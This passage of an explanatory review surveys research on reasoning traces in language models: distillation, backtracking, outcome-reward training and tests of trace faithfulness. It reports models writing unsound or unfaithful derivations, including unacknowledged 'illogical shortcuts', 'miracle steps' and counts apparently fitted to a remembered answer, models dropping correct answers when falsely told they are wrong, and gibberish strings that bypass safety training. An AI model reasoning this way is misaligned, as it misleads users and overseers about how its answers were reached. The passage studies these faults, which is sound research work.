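Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, applied a similar method to pretrained models and reading comprehension. Each training trace had two steps, naming the type of question and then quoting the facts needed to answer it. One question asks where a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University. In the correct trace, the question type is "during" and the quoted fact is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers used the wrong question type and the wrong facts but kept the right answer.

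The experiments used three datasets. CoTemp QA contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real Bing search queries, and bAbI tests simple deductions from short passages.

| Dataset | Student | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, correct traces | Accuracy, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
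| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

The students did best with incorrect traces on CoTemp QA, with correct traces on MARCO, and with no traces on bAbI. But a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored higher on CoTemp QA with correct traces (82.0%) than with incorrect ones (79.3%). The experiments therefore show no dependable benefit from either correct or incorrect traces.

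The students gave a right answer after a wrong trace on 25.7% of all test questions in CoTemp QA, 32.7% in MARCO and 71.5% in bAbI. In MARCO, the answer and the trace were both right on only 2.5% of questions. But a wrong trace can still contain the information needed for the answer. In the museum example, Qwen3-1.7B quoted the right fact but called the relation "equal" instead of "during". Across CoTemp QA, students that learned from correct traces named the relation correctly less than half the time but found the right facts about 79% of the time. Even the students that learned from wrong facts quoted the right ones in 57% and 74% of cases, so their traces were wrong less often than their training data.

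Bhambri and colleagues also compared accuracy with readability. They trained students on raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, on summaries or explanations of those traces, and on the correct two-step traces. The raw traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. A hundred people then rated the traces on five-point scales, with each person seeing only one kind. The raw traces scored 3.31 for helping readers understand the conclusion, compared with 4.29 for the explanations, 4.53 for the summaries and 4.86 for the two-step traces. The raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31 for the two-step traces. These ratings don't measure whether the reasoning was valid, since a sound argument can be tiring to read.

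A student trained on mostly sound traces can still write unsound ones. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, from 74.7% to 84.1% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used. The error rate in its reasoning steps also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's error rate was 17.3%, so the student cannot have copied most of its errors directly. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate rose less, from 22.8% to 30.6%. Selecting traces by their final answer is not a complete safeguard. According to *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a controlled study by Lee and colleagues found that traces written to justify a known answer can make distillation worse even when that answer is correct.

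### Traces as cues for retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University ran the maze and reading experiments. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) generalize from them in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They accept that models do better when they write something before answering, but argue that this text need not describe how the model reaches its answer. They want researchers to stop calling it reasoning or thinking.

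They suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, an addition A is useful if

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

On this view, training teaches the model to produce a suitable A for each task, and A need not make sense to a person. The position paper cites strings of gibberish that can bypass chatbots' safety training, which shows that text can steer a model without meaning anything to a reader. Kambhampati described the process to Quanta Magazine as "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compared a trace to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

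However, the inequality does not show why A helps. A sound derivation also satisfies it. For example, a model that has written the products 230 and 161 can add them, which makes it more likely to reach 391. To support the retrieval account over the derivation account, an experiment has to show that the meaning of the steps makes no difference.

Kambhampati and colleagues also make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They accept that traces can have a meaning people can interpret, and argue only that traces need not have one and that users should not rely on it. Their practical concern is misplaced trust. In a further study by the group, people who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when it came with a trace. In the position paper, the group therefore recommends verifying the solution itself.

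### Replies to the retrieval account

A model can benefit from learning to write irrelevant traces, so useful traces need not be valid. But we can't infer from this how a model trained to write relevant traces uses them, because the two models have different weights and may work differently. Results from models trained from scratch also may not apply to pretrained models. The tokens of a search trace have no prior meaning to a model with random weights, whereas a pretrained model has already learned how words and numbers relate to one another.

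An appendix to *Beyond Semantics* tests this second point. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 branching mazes, with the search traces written in English. Swapped traces gave lower accuracy than correct ones on all five types of test maze. On mazes with long corridors, the scores were 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. Training on paths alone gave 78.2% on those mazes and beat the swapped traces on four of the five types. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the model before fine-tuning, which scored 1.3%. But the comparison with paths alone suggests that this improvement came from the correct paths and that the swapped traces added little or nothing.

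The advantage of swapped traces also failed to carry over to arithmetic, even in small models trained from scratch. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, report this result in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They trained models with 124 million weights on problems of up to 15 operations from iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but most of its successes were on short ones. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations and only 20% of those with 15. On problems of 20 to 23 operations it scored about 17%, close to the 15% that a program would get by always answering zero. A model trained on correct traces scored between 58% and 83% on the same problems.

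The model could probably solve short problems internally, regardless of what it wrote, but needed relevant steps for long ones. Those steps did not have to be valid, though. When Puduppully and colleagues applied a 10% shuffle to the training traces, the model scored 60.1% on the longest problems, slightly above the 58.0% of the model trained on clean traces, even though none of the traces it wrote passed the check. A 30% shuffle reduced the score to 27.8%. Even the model trained only on valid traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of the longest problems it answered correctly. More than half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and notation but used the wrong quantities, which a casual reader could easily miss.

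The position paper cites Li and colleagues' experiment with corrupted digits as further support, but some of the results count against it. If the words of a trace were only cues, replacing the last 30% of the digits should not have cut accuracy from 62.0% to 2.7%. The results for shuffled steps are harder to classify. Li and colleagues treat the order of steps as structure rather than content, but in an argument the order is part of the logic. A step that adds two products has to come after the steps that compute them, and "wait" makes sense only after something that needs correcting. If shuffling the teacher's steps makes a student less accurate, the student had been learning something about how one step depends on another.

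Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, disagrees with Kambhampati. When Quanta Magazine asked him whether methods outside the trace had helped to produce the unit distance proof, he replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read its chain of thought. The proof is hard to explain as retrieval unless retrieval includes combining known ideas in a new way, which is difficult to distinguish from reasoning. But OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model, so readers can't tell from it whether the original steps were valid or whether the proof depended on them.

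## Can a student use the reasoning habits it copies?

Besides the steps of a solution, a teacher's traces can show habits such as checking a result, weighing an alternative or backtracking, which means dropping one line of reasoning to try another. The damaged-trace experiments showed that students can copy the wording of these habits without becoming more accurate. A student that writes "let me reconsider" is using the habit only if doing so at least sometimes leads it from a wrong answer to a right one.

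### Imitating ChatGPT

This worry predates reasoning models. By early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' outputs with ChatGPT's without knowing which were which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

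Standard tests showed no such progress. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest model scored 20% before training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitators did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. ChatGPT's own second answer matched its first in this respect only 83% of the time.

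Narrow imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%. Later reasoning distillation is closer to this second experiment, because the traces usually cover the kind of problem being tested. The traces also show working, and the students start from stronger base models. The experiments with mathematics traces showed that the gains are real.

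Distillation also transfers style. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether the copied reasoning habits produced it.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested whether students benefit from copying a teacher's habit of rechecking answers. They took correct mathematics traces in which the teacher had rechecked so often that it reached the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting the traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Two students, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion, scored 4.05 points higher on average when trained on traces with six candidate answers than on traces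 with one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from correcting those answers after rechecking. Kang and colleagues suspect that the extra text helps by showing several routes to the same answer.

### A chemistry student that stopped backtracking

In October 2026, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues at Stanford followed one student's reasoning habits through each stage of training in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. The researchers trained the student, Qwen3-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from the starting molecules. Molecules can be written as strings of letters and symbols, so a program can check the answer exactly. They took the reactions from US patents, using 40,000 for training and 5,000 for testing.

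The teacher, an open model called Kimi K3, wrote one trace for each training reaction. After distillation, the researchers trained the student on its own attempts in two stages. First, the student made eight attempts at each training reaction, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Then they paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one and trained the student to prefer the correct one.

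| Stage | Accuracy | Traces with any backtracking | Change in accuracy when told "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 100% | Not tested |
| After distillation | 31.0% | 12.6% | −3.7 points |
| After training on its own correct traces | 38.9% | 13.6% | −4.1 points |
| After preference training | 42.8% | 14.6% | −9.2 points |

Formatting alone does not explain the low starting score. With worked examples in the prompt, the original model put 89% of its finished answers in the right format, but its accuracy stayed between 1% and 2%. More than half of its valid answers just repeated the starting material.

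To measure backtracking, the researchers counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively". The original model used at least one in every trace, but this evidently helped little. Only 10.6% of traces from the teacher, Kimi K3, contained any, and the distilled student learned from it to backtrack about as rarely.

Aneesh and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the teacher backtracked so little. They had shown it the correct product before it wrote each trace, which gave it little reason to backtrack, and they had asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings. The study did not separate these causes, so it does not show that distillation always suppresses backtracking. But *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that in physics, too, a fine-tuned model backtracked less than the original, even though it wrote longer traces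 (8,361 tokens on average against 7,148).

The chemistry student could produce the missing phrases on request. After distillation, asking it to consider at least two products and look for mistakes raised its rate of backtracking phrases 2.4-fold. Its accuracy rose by 0.14 points, well within noise, and the same request slightly lowered accuracy at both later stages. Asking it to think longer did not help either. After distillation, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with this request, though the loss came from answers the checking program could not read.

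Phrase counts are a crude measure, and the researchers had not yet validated them against human judgment, so they also tracked the molecules that the student wrote down. After distillation, only 8% of its traces included a move from one new molecule to another. About 17% of those moves were to the right product and 4% were away from it. The rest were between two other molecules, some of which were probably intermediate stages of the reaction. Some of the student's revisions may therefore have been useful, but they were rare.

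### How the student responded to criticism

The last column of the table comes from a different test. The researchers told the model that its answer was incorrect, even when it was right, and asked for the correct product. For comparison, they also tried a neutral request to review the answer. When told it was wrong, the final model abandoned 32.3% of its right answers and corrected only 6.4% of its wrong ones. After the neutral request, it abandoned 3.6% of its right answers.

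Giving way to an objection can be reasonable, because people who object often have a good reason. But a model that could use the objection to find its mistakes would have corrected more of them. When the final model retried a reaction without feedback, it corrected 17.4% of its wrong answers, nearly three times as many as after an objection. The chat software made the test harder by deleting earlier traces, so the model saw its previous answer but could not search the reasoning behind it for the faulty step.

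Training the student on its own work also did little to widen the range of reactions it could solve. Between distillation and the final stage, its single-try accuracy, measured by repeated sampling, rose by about 13 points, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine tries rose only from 63.8% to 67.9%. Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the student cannot determine when and how to revise. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

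A larger student got much more from the same traces. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 26.3%, when it often ran out of tokens before finishing, to 79.0% after distillation alone. That is well above the 57.4% that Kimi K3 scored when it could not see the product, partly because many entries in the dataset omit the chemical that drives the reaction. Kimi K3 tends to answer that nothing happens in these cases, while the student had learned from the patents that something does. The researchers did not repeat the tests of backtracking and criticism on the larger student, so it may not share the smaller student's weaknesses.

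### Teaching very small models to check themselves

The chemistry traces contained little self-checking to copy, but in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026), self-checking was one of the main habits the traces were meant to teach, along with admitting uncertainty and responding to feedback. Sadasivan used models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion weights. For each training example, one teacher model drafted an answer, a second made it more rigorous, a third criticised it, and the second then wrote a final version. Sadasivan trained most of the students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

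Training Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 36.0% to 28.0% when responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. An earlier test had shown a rise from 14.6% to 29.9%, but it cut off every response at 512 tokens, which hurt the original model more. An apparent gain in awareness of uncertainty, as rated by a language model judge, also disappeared once the judge used the same instructions for both models.

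Sadasivan then used scripted conversations to tell each model that its first answer was wrong. The original model recovered in 10.5% of cases and the trained one in 7.5%. The trained model had learned to write "let me reconsider" but had become no better at revising, which Sadasivan calls "self-correction theater".

Two larger students also got worse. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a coding test. Gemma 4 E2B, trained on French cooking, covered 37.9% of the required facts, down from 45.2%, even though its training examples contained the right facts. Sadasivan argues that training favoured the style because every example shared it while the facts varied, much as one would expect from the token-by-token loss. The coding result is weaker evidence because 89% of the teachers' responses were essays instead of code, and the student also wrote essays about code.

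These failures may also depend on the training method. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on computer-generated school word problems in which a wrong step was followed immediately by its correction. Models that saw such examples from the start of training became more accurate than models given the same amount of error-free text, even when about half of the steps had an error inserted before them. They also rarely made such errors. LoRA training on corrections did not significantly improve a model that had already learned from error-free solutions, but full fine-tuning on enough corrections did.

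Mistakes were much easier to detect than to correct. When models had been trained only on correct solutions, a probe could detect about 60% of their mistakes from their internal activity as soon as they made them. A student's internal activity may therefore indicate that a step is wrong even when the student cannot correct it.

### When training on backtracking helps

The best evidence that models can learn to use backtracking comes from puzzles that require search. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Sudoku and on Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Some models learned from full records of a program's search, including dead ends. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, and a checker picked out any that succeeded.

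Given equal computing power, the backtracking models did better than independent attempts on Sudoku and worse on Countdown. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to depth, because a Sudoku solution needs a much longer series of choices. On Countdown, the backtracking model had copied the program's inefficient search order and its practice of writing out every step. Leaving one step out of the training records made the model perform about as well as the independent attempts.

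Reinforcement learning then changed the result on Countdown. After being rewarded for correct solutions to puzzles it had seen in training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of new ones, compared with 57% for the search program that had written its training records. The model also hit dead ends on different puzzles than the program did, so it was no longer just reproducing the program's search.

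In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each pretrained model on artificial traces with a fixed number of backtracks, then applied reinforcement learning. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B. In Arc-1D, the easiest task, the model must find the rule that turns one row of numbers into another.

| Puzzle | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
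|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Sudoku | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

A larger Qwen model and a Llama model showed the same general pattern, with no backtracks working best for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and at least five for Sudoku. The scores of zero show how unstable the training could be, so the exact best number of backtracks for Sudoku is unreliable. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage failed on Sudoku. The model never wrote a correct solution that training could reinforce, so the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting.

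The puzzle experiments had two conditions that the chemistry study lacked. A puzzle solver can recognise a dead end by applying the rules, but the chemistry student had no comparable way to test a proposed product. The puzzle traces also contained backtracking often enough for later training to reinforce the useful cases. Later training rewarded the chemistry student for correct answers too, but about 87% of its traces contained no backtracking to reinforce.

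Attempts to meet the second condition directly have had mixed success. *Project Aletheia* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned on 496 traces in which a teacher ran into a contradiction in a logic problem and repaired it. The model learned to do the same, but in only 5% of cases. A comparison model trained on traces without the repairs did not learn to do it. Chen (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, built training examples from a model's own failed attempts and reports higher scores and more self-correction. Aneesh and colleagues propose something similar for chemistry, using failed syntheses with a diagnosis of the failure and a way to recover.

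## Does a right answer after reinforcement learning mean a right derivation?

The program used in RLVR checks only the final answer, so training can reinforce flawed derivations as well as sound ones. A right answer with an unsound derivation is a false positive, and finding out how common these are requires reading the steps.

### Six kinds of false positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a base model with four billion weights on about 9,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024 and three other test sets. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics read the solutions and sorted the false positives into six kinds.

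| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to produce the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | The model tests a few values of n and asserts the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, the right expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
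| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest one is | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | The model finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

To illustrate numerical coincidence, the researchers strike out both 6s in 16/64 and get 1/4, which is correct. Striking out both 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but that is wrong because 13/34 is about 0.38.

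One of the model's own solutions worked in a similar way. The problem described a process with three moves (reflect a point, shift it, reflect it again), gave the point's position after six rounds and asked where it had started. The model counted each move as a round, so it undid only six moves, or two rounds. Two rounds of this process return any point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six.

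Some of these faults are more serious than others. An examiner might take off a mark for the missing check on x, but would give no marks for cancelling the 6s. The mildest kind of fault is the most common, so the total makes the model's reasoning look somewhat worse than it is. Even so, human graders rejected the derivation in 152 (38%) of the 403 right answers they read from this model.

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to grade more solutions than people could read. Their "verified" pass rate counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and a derivation that the judge accepts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the ordinary pass rate was about 58% and the verified rate was 26.7%. The judge accepted none of the derivations for more than half of the problems solved by the ordinary measure.

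The judge rejected 41 of the 251 solutions that human graders accepted, which widens the gap. It also accepted 8 of the 152 that they rejected, which narrows the gap because one wrongly accepted solution among 1,024 is enough to count a problem as solved.

### Answers without working

Miracle steps look as if the model already had the answer and inserted it when the derivation failed. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model answer without any working and collecting its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. They included it for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

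Blind guessing would do much worse. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The researchers think that the model remembers many answers from its original training text, but they describe the link between memory and miracle steps as a correlation. A model that produces the right answer among 64 candidates may also be unable to identify which one is right. The model had access to 63% of the other answers too, so access alone does not explain why some derivations fail through a miracle step and others through an ordinary slip.

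Stronger models can make the same mistakes. The researchers picked 32 problems that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound derivation. They gave four leading models of 2025 one attempt at each problem, and people graded the results. Of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 4 were false positives (14%). The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet (42%) and 12 of 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini (48%).

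These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems, because the researchers chose the set to provoke the fault. The developers have also since replaced all four models. Some of o4-mini's apparent faults may be omissions, since it wrote very terse solutions. Several of the failures were gaps in an argument that was otherwise on track. In one geometry problem, every model overlooked that four points on a line could come in more than one order. In another, Claude found the only valid pair of numbers by trial, reported that a few other pairs had failed, and declared that no others were valid.

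### Why outcome rewards might favour sound steps

Training can reduce a model's false positives and still leave many. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that RLVR tends to reduce them, and support this with a theorem about GRPO.

Take a model's attempts at one question, and call a trace sound if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of traces that are sound. Let α be the share of sound traces that end in the right answer, and β the share of unsound traces that do. The theorem makes two assumptions:

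- Sound traces succeed more often than unsound ones, so α is greater than β.
- The group of attempts is large enough for its average to be stable, and it contains both successes and failures.

The mean reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. A sound trace earns α on average, which exceeds the mean by (1 − p)(α − β), and an unsound trace falls short of it by p(α − β). GRPO divides both differences by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the expected advantages are

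sound trace: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound trace: −p(α − β) / σ

Sound traces therefore become more likely on average, even though the checking program does not evaluate them. The reasoning is the same as in the slope formula for "let me check", with the soundness of the trace in place of the phrase. It applies only to the training questions, not to new ones.

To test their view, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which uses the pass@k formula but counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its trace are correct. If 2 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only one of those two has a correct trace, pass@5 is 78% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

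The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained with RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller reasoning model judged each trace three times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up when both models had many attempts, which a later section discusses. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training cutoff.

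Training made less difference on two easier test sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could already solve most of the problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. It made no difference on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers with sound traces began to rise almost immediately.

The judge model in these experiments had only eight billion parameters, though the researchers checked its verdicts on some of the hardest problems by hand. CoT-Pass@K also requires traces to be complete, so a model that learned to write out more of its working could score higher without getting better at finding the argument.

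### Illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems

Whether α exceeds β depends on the model and the problems. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, provide figures from which to estimate both. They studied 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates, excluding those with easily guessed answers. They searched six models' right answers for illogical shortcuts, which are steps that plainly do not follow but help the model reach its answer, and which it never acknowledges. A language model flagged candidates, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

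One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single combination for n = 2, saw that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The problem comes from the December 2024 exam, which was held after the model's training data ended, so the model probably guessed the answer from small cases instead of remembering it.

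| Model | Right answers | Share with an illogical shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 114 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 1.2% |

These rates are far below 38% partly because the definition is much narrower and would not count a missing check on x. The models that reason at length did better in both pairs, but neither pair isolates the effect of RLVR. The two rows for Claude compare one model with extended thinking off and on, not before and after training. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in training, but R1 took two shortcuts and V3 took three, a difference that could be chance.

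In a follow-up that bears on the theorem, Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude make two more attempts at each of the 13 problems on which it had used a shortcut without extended thinking. Of the 26 new attempts, 17 contained a shortcut, and 5 of those reached the right answer. Of the 9 without a shortcut, 8 were right. That puts α at about 89% and β at about 29%. The sample is small, and a trace without a blatant shortcut may still have subtler faults. But the gap is wide, and on problems like these an outcome reward would strongly discourage bad arguments.

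A reader who checks one trace at a time can also miss bad arguments. In another experiment, the same researchers asked 4,834 factual yes-or-no questions in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that such a comparison makes no sense between continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to see both to notice the contradiction. By a strict criterion, such contradictions affected 13.5% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

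### When the model already knows the answer

Memory raises β because a model that can recall the answer will often give it even after a bad derivation, so the advantage of sound traces shrinks. The figures below come from the theorem's formulas, assuming that 30% of traces are sound.

| Situation | α | β | Advantage of a sound trace | Advantage of an unsound trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little recall | 90% | 30% | +0.84 | −0.36 |
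| Frequent recall | 90% | 80% | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Recall as reliable as working | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Recall more reliable than working | 80% | 90% | −0.21 | +0.09 |

In the last row, training favours unsound traces. This could happen if long derivations sometimes end in a mistake that makes the answer wrong, while a model that recalls the answer avoids that risk. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way and that RLVR may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

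One of the printed solutions, from the base model, looks like recall. In the problem, from AIME 2024, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. The model counted the colourings that allow this separately for each number of blue corners.

| Blue corners | Model's count | True count |
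|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

A suitable rotation always exists when two or three corners are blue, so the model was wrong to exclude any of these colourings. Its last three counts are off by −8, −16 and +24, so the errors cancel. It seems more likely that the model fitted its counts to a total it had seen before than that three independent mistakes cancelled by luck.

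Wen and colleagues' training run shows the same weakness on a larger scale. They counted a training question as easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its traces were still flawed. On those questions, flawed traces must have led to correct answers nearly as often as sound ones. The researchers expect β to fall during training, but here it seems to have risen. Once every attempt at a question succeeds, the reward can't correct the remaining flaws.

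### How sound are the solutions of 2026 models?

Models did poorly on early tests of full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked leading models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%.

By 2026 the best models had improved greatly. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tested models on 382 hard competition problems and gave credit only when the final answer was right and every step followed from something earlier or from standard mathematics. GPT-5.6-Sol earned credit on 93.4% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on 8.1%. The problems that earned no credit include wrong answers as well as right answers with incomplete derivations, so by this standard GPT-5.6-Sol reached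 a right answer without an adequate derivation on at most 6.6% of problems.

A language model graded the solutions, and it agreed with a more careful check on 93.5% of 200 solutions. The scores also depend on how much a model writes. When Petrov and colleagues asked for the shortest possible proofs, the typical model lost about 11 points because it skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. Such a model may still know how to fill the gaps, so a failed completeness check is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a false step.

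On harder problems, a right answer is weaker evidence of a right derivation. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and expert-level questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for right answers that the model had reached by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of three language models judged that 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers were reached this way, as were 21.0% of GPT-5.5's, 23.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. Gemini's figure may be low partly because Gemini was on the panel. Models did not judge their own work, so the other two judges both had to agree before one of Gemini's answers was counted.

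Some of these shortcuts are valid. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found a set with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem called for number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves the answer is correct.

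The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified in a sample of 300 solutions. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. At those error rates, it would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions really contained a shortcut, which may well be true of the stronger models.

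Another experiment gives better evidence that shortcuts hide a lack of ability. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and to decline any problem they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of problems. The share of problems with a right answer and no shortcut fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, rather than rising to compensate. On medium-difficulty mathematics problems, however, one version of the instructions raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes taken a shortcut when they could have found a proper derivation.

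Studies of university and research mathematics find that models' proofs fail at a few decisive steps. Experts who graded five models for *QEDBENCH* (2026) found nearly perfect results where a standard method applies. In analysis, which demands more precise logic, many proofs earned high marks without being fully rigorous. *QEDBENCH* concludes that models "have learned the *form* of graduate-level reasoning" but often miss the exact implications. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines eight failed proofs of research-level statements. In all eight, the model used a premise it needed without justifying it, and the surrounding text read fluently.

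## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Researchers test whether a model used its written steps by changing them and seeing what happens to the answer. Reading the steps is not enough to tell, as the recited trace for 23 × 17 showed.

### Ways to change a trace

Many current tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapted three of them to score single traces instead of whole datasets. Each possible result of these tests has more than one explanation.

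| Change to the trace | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
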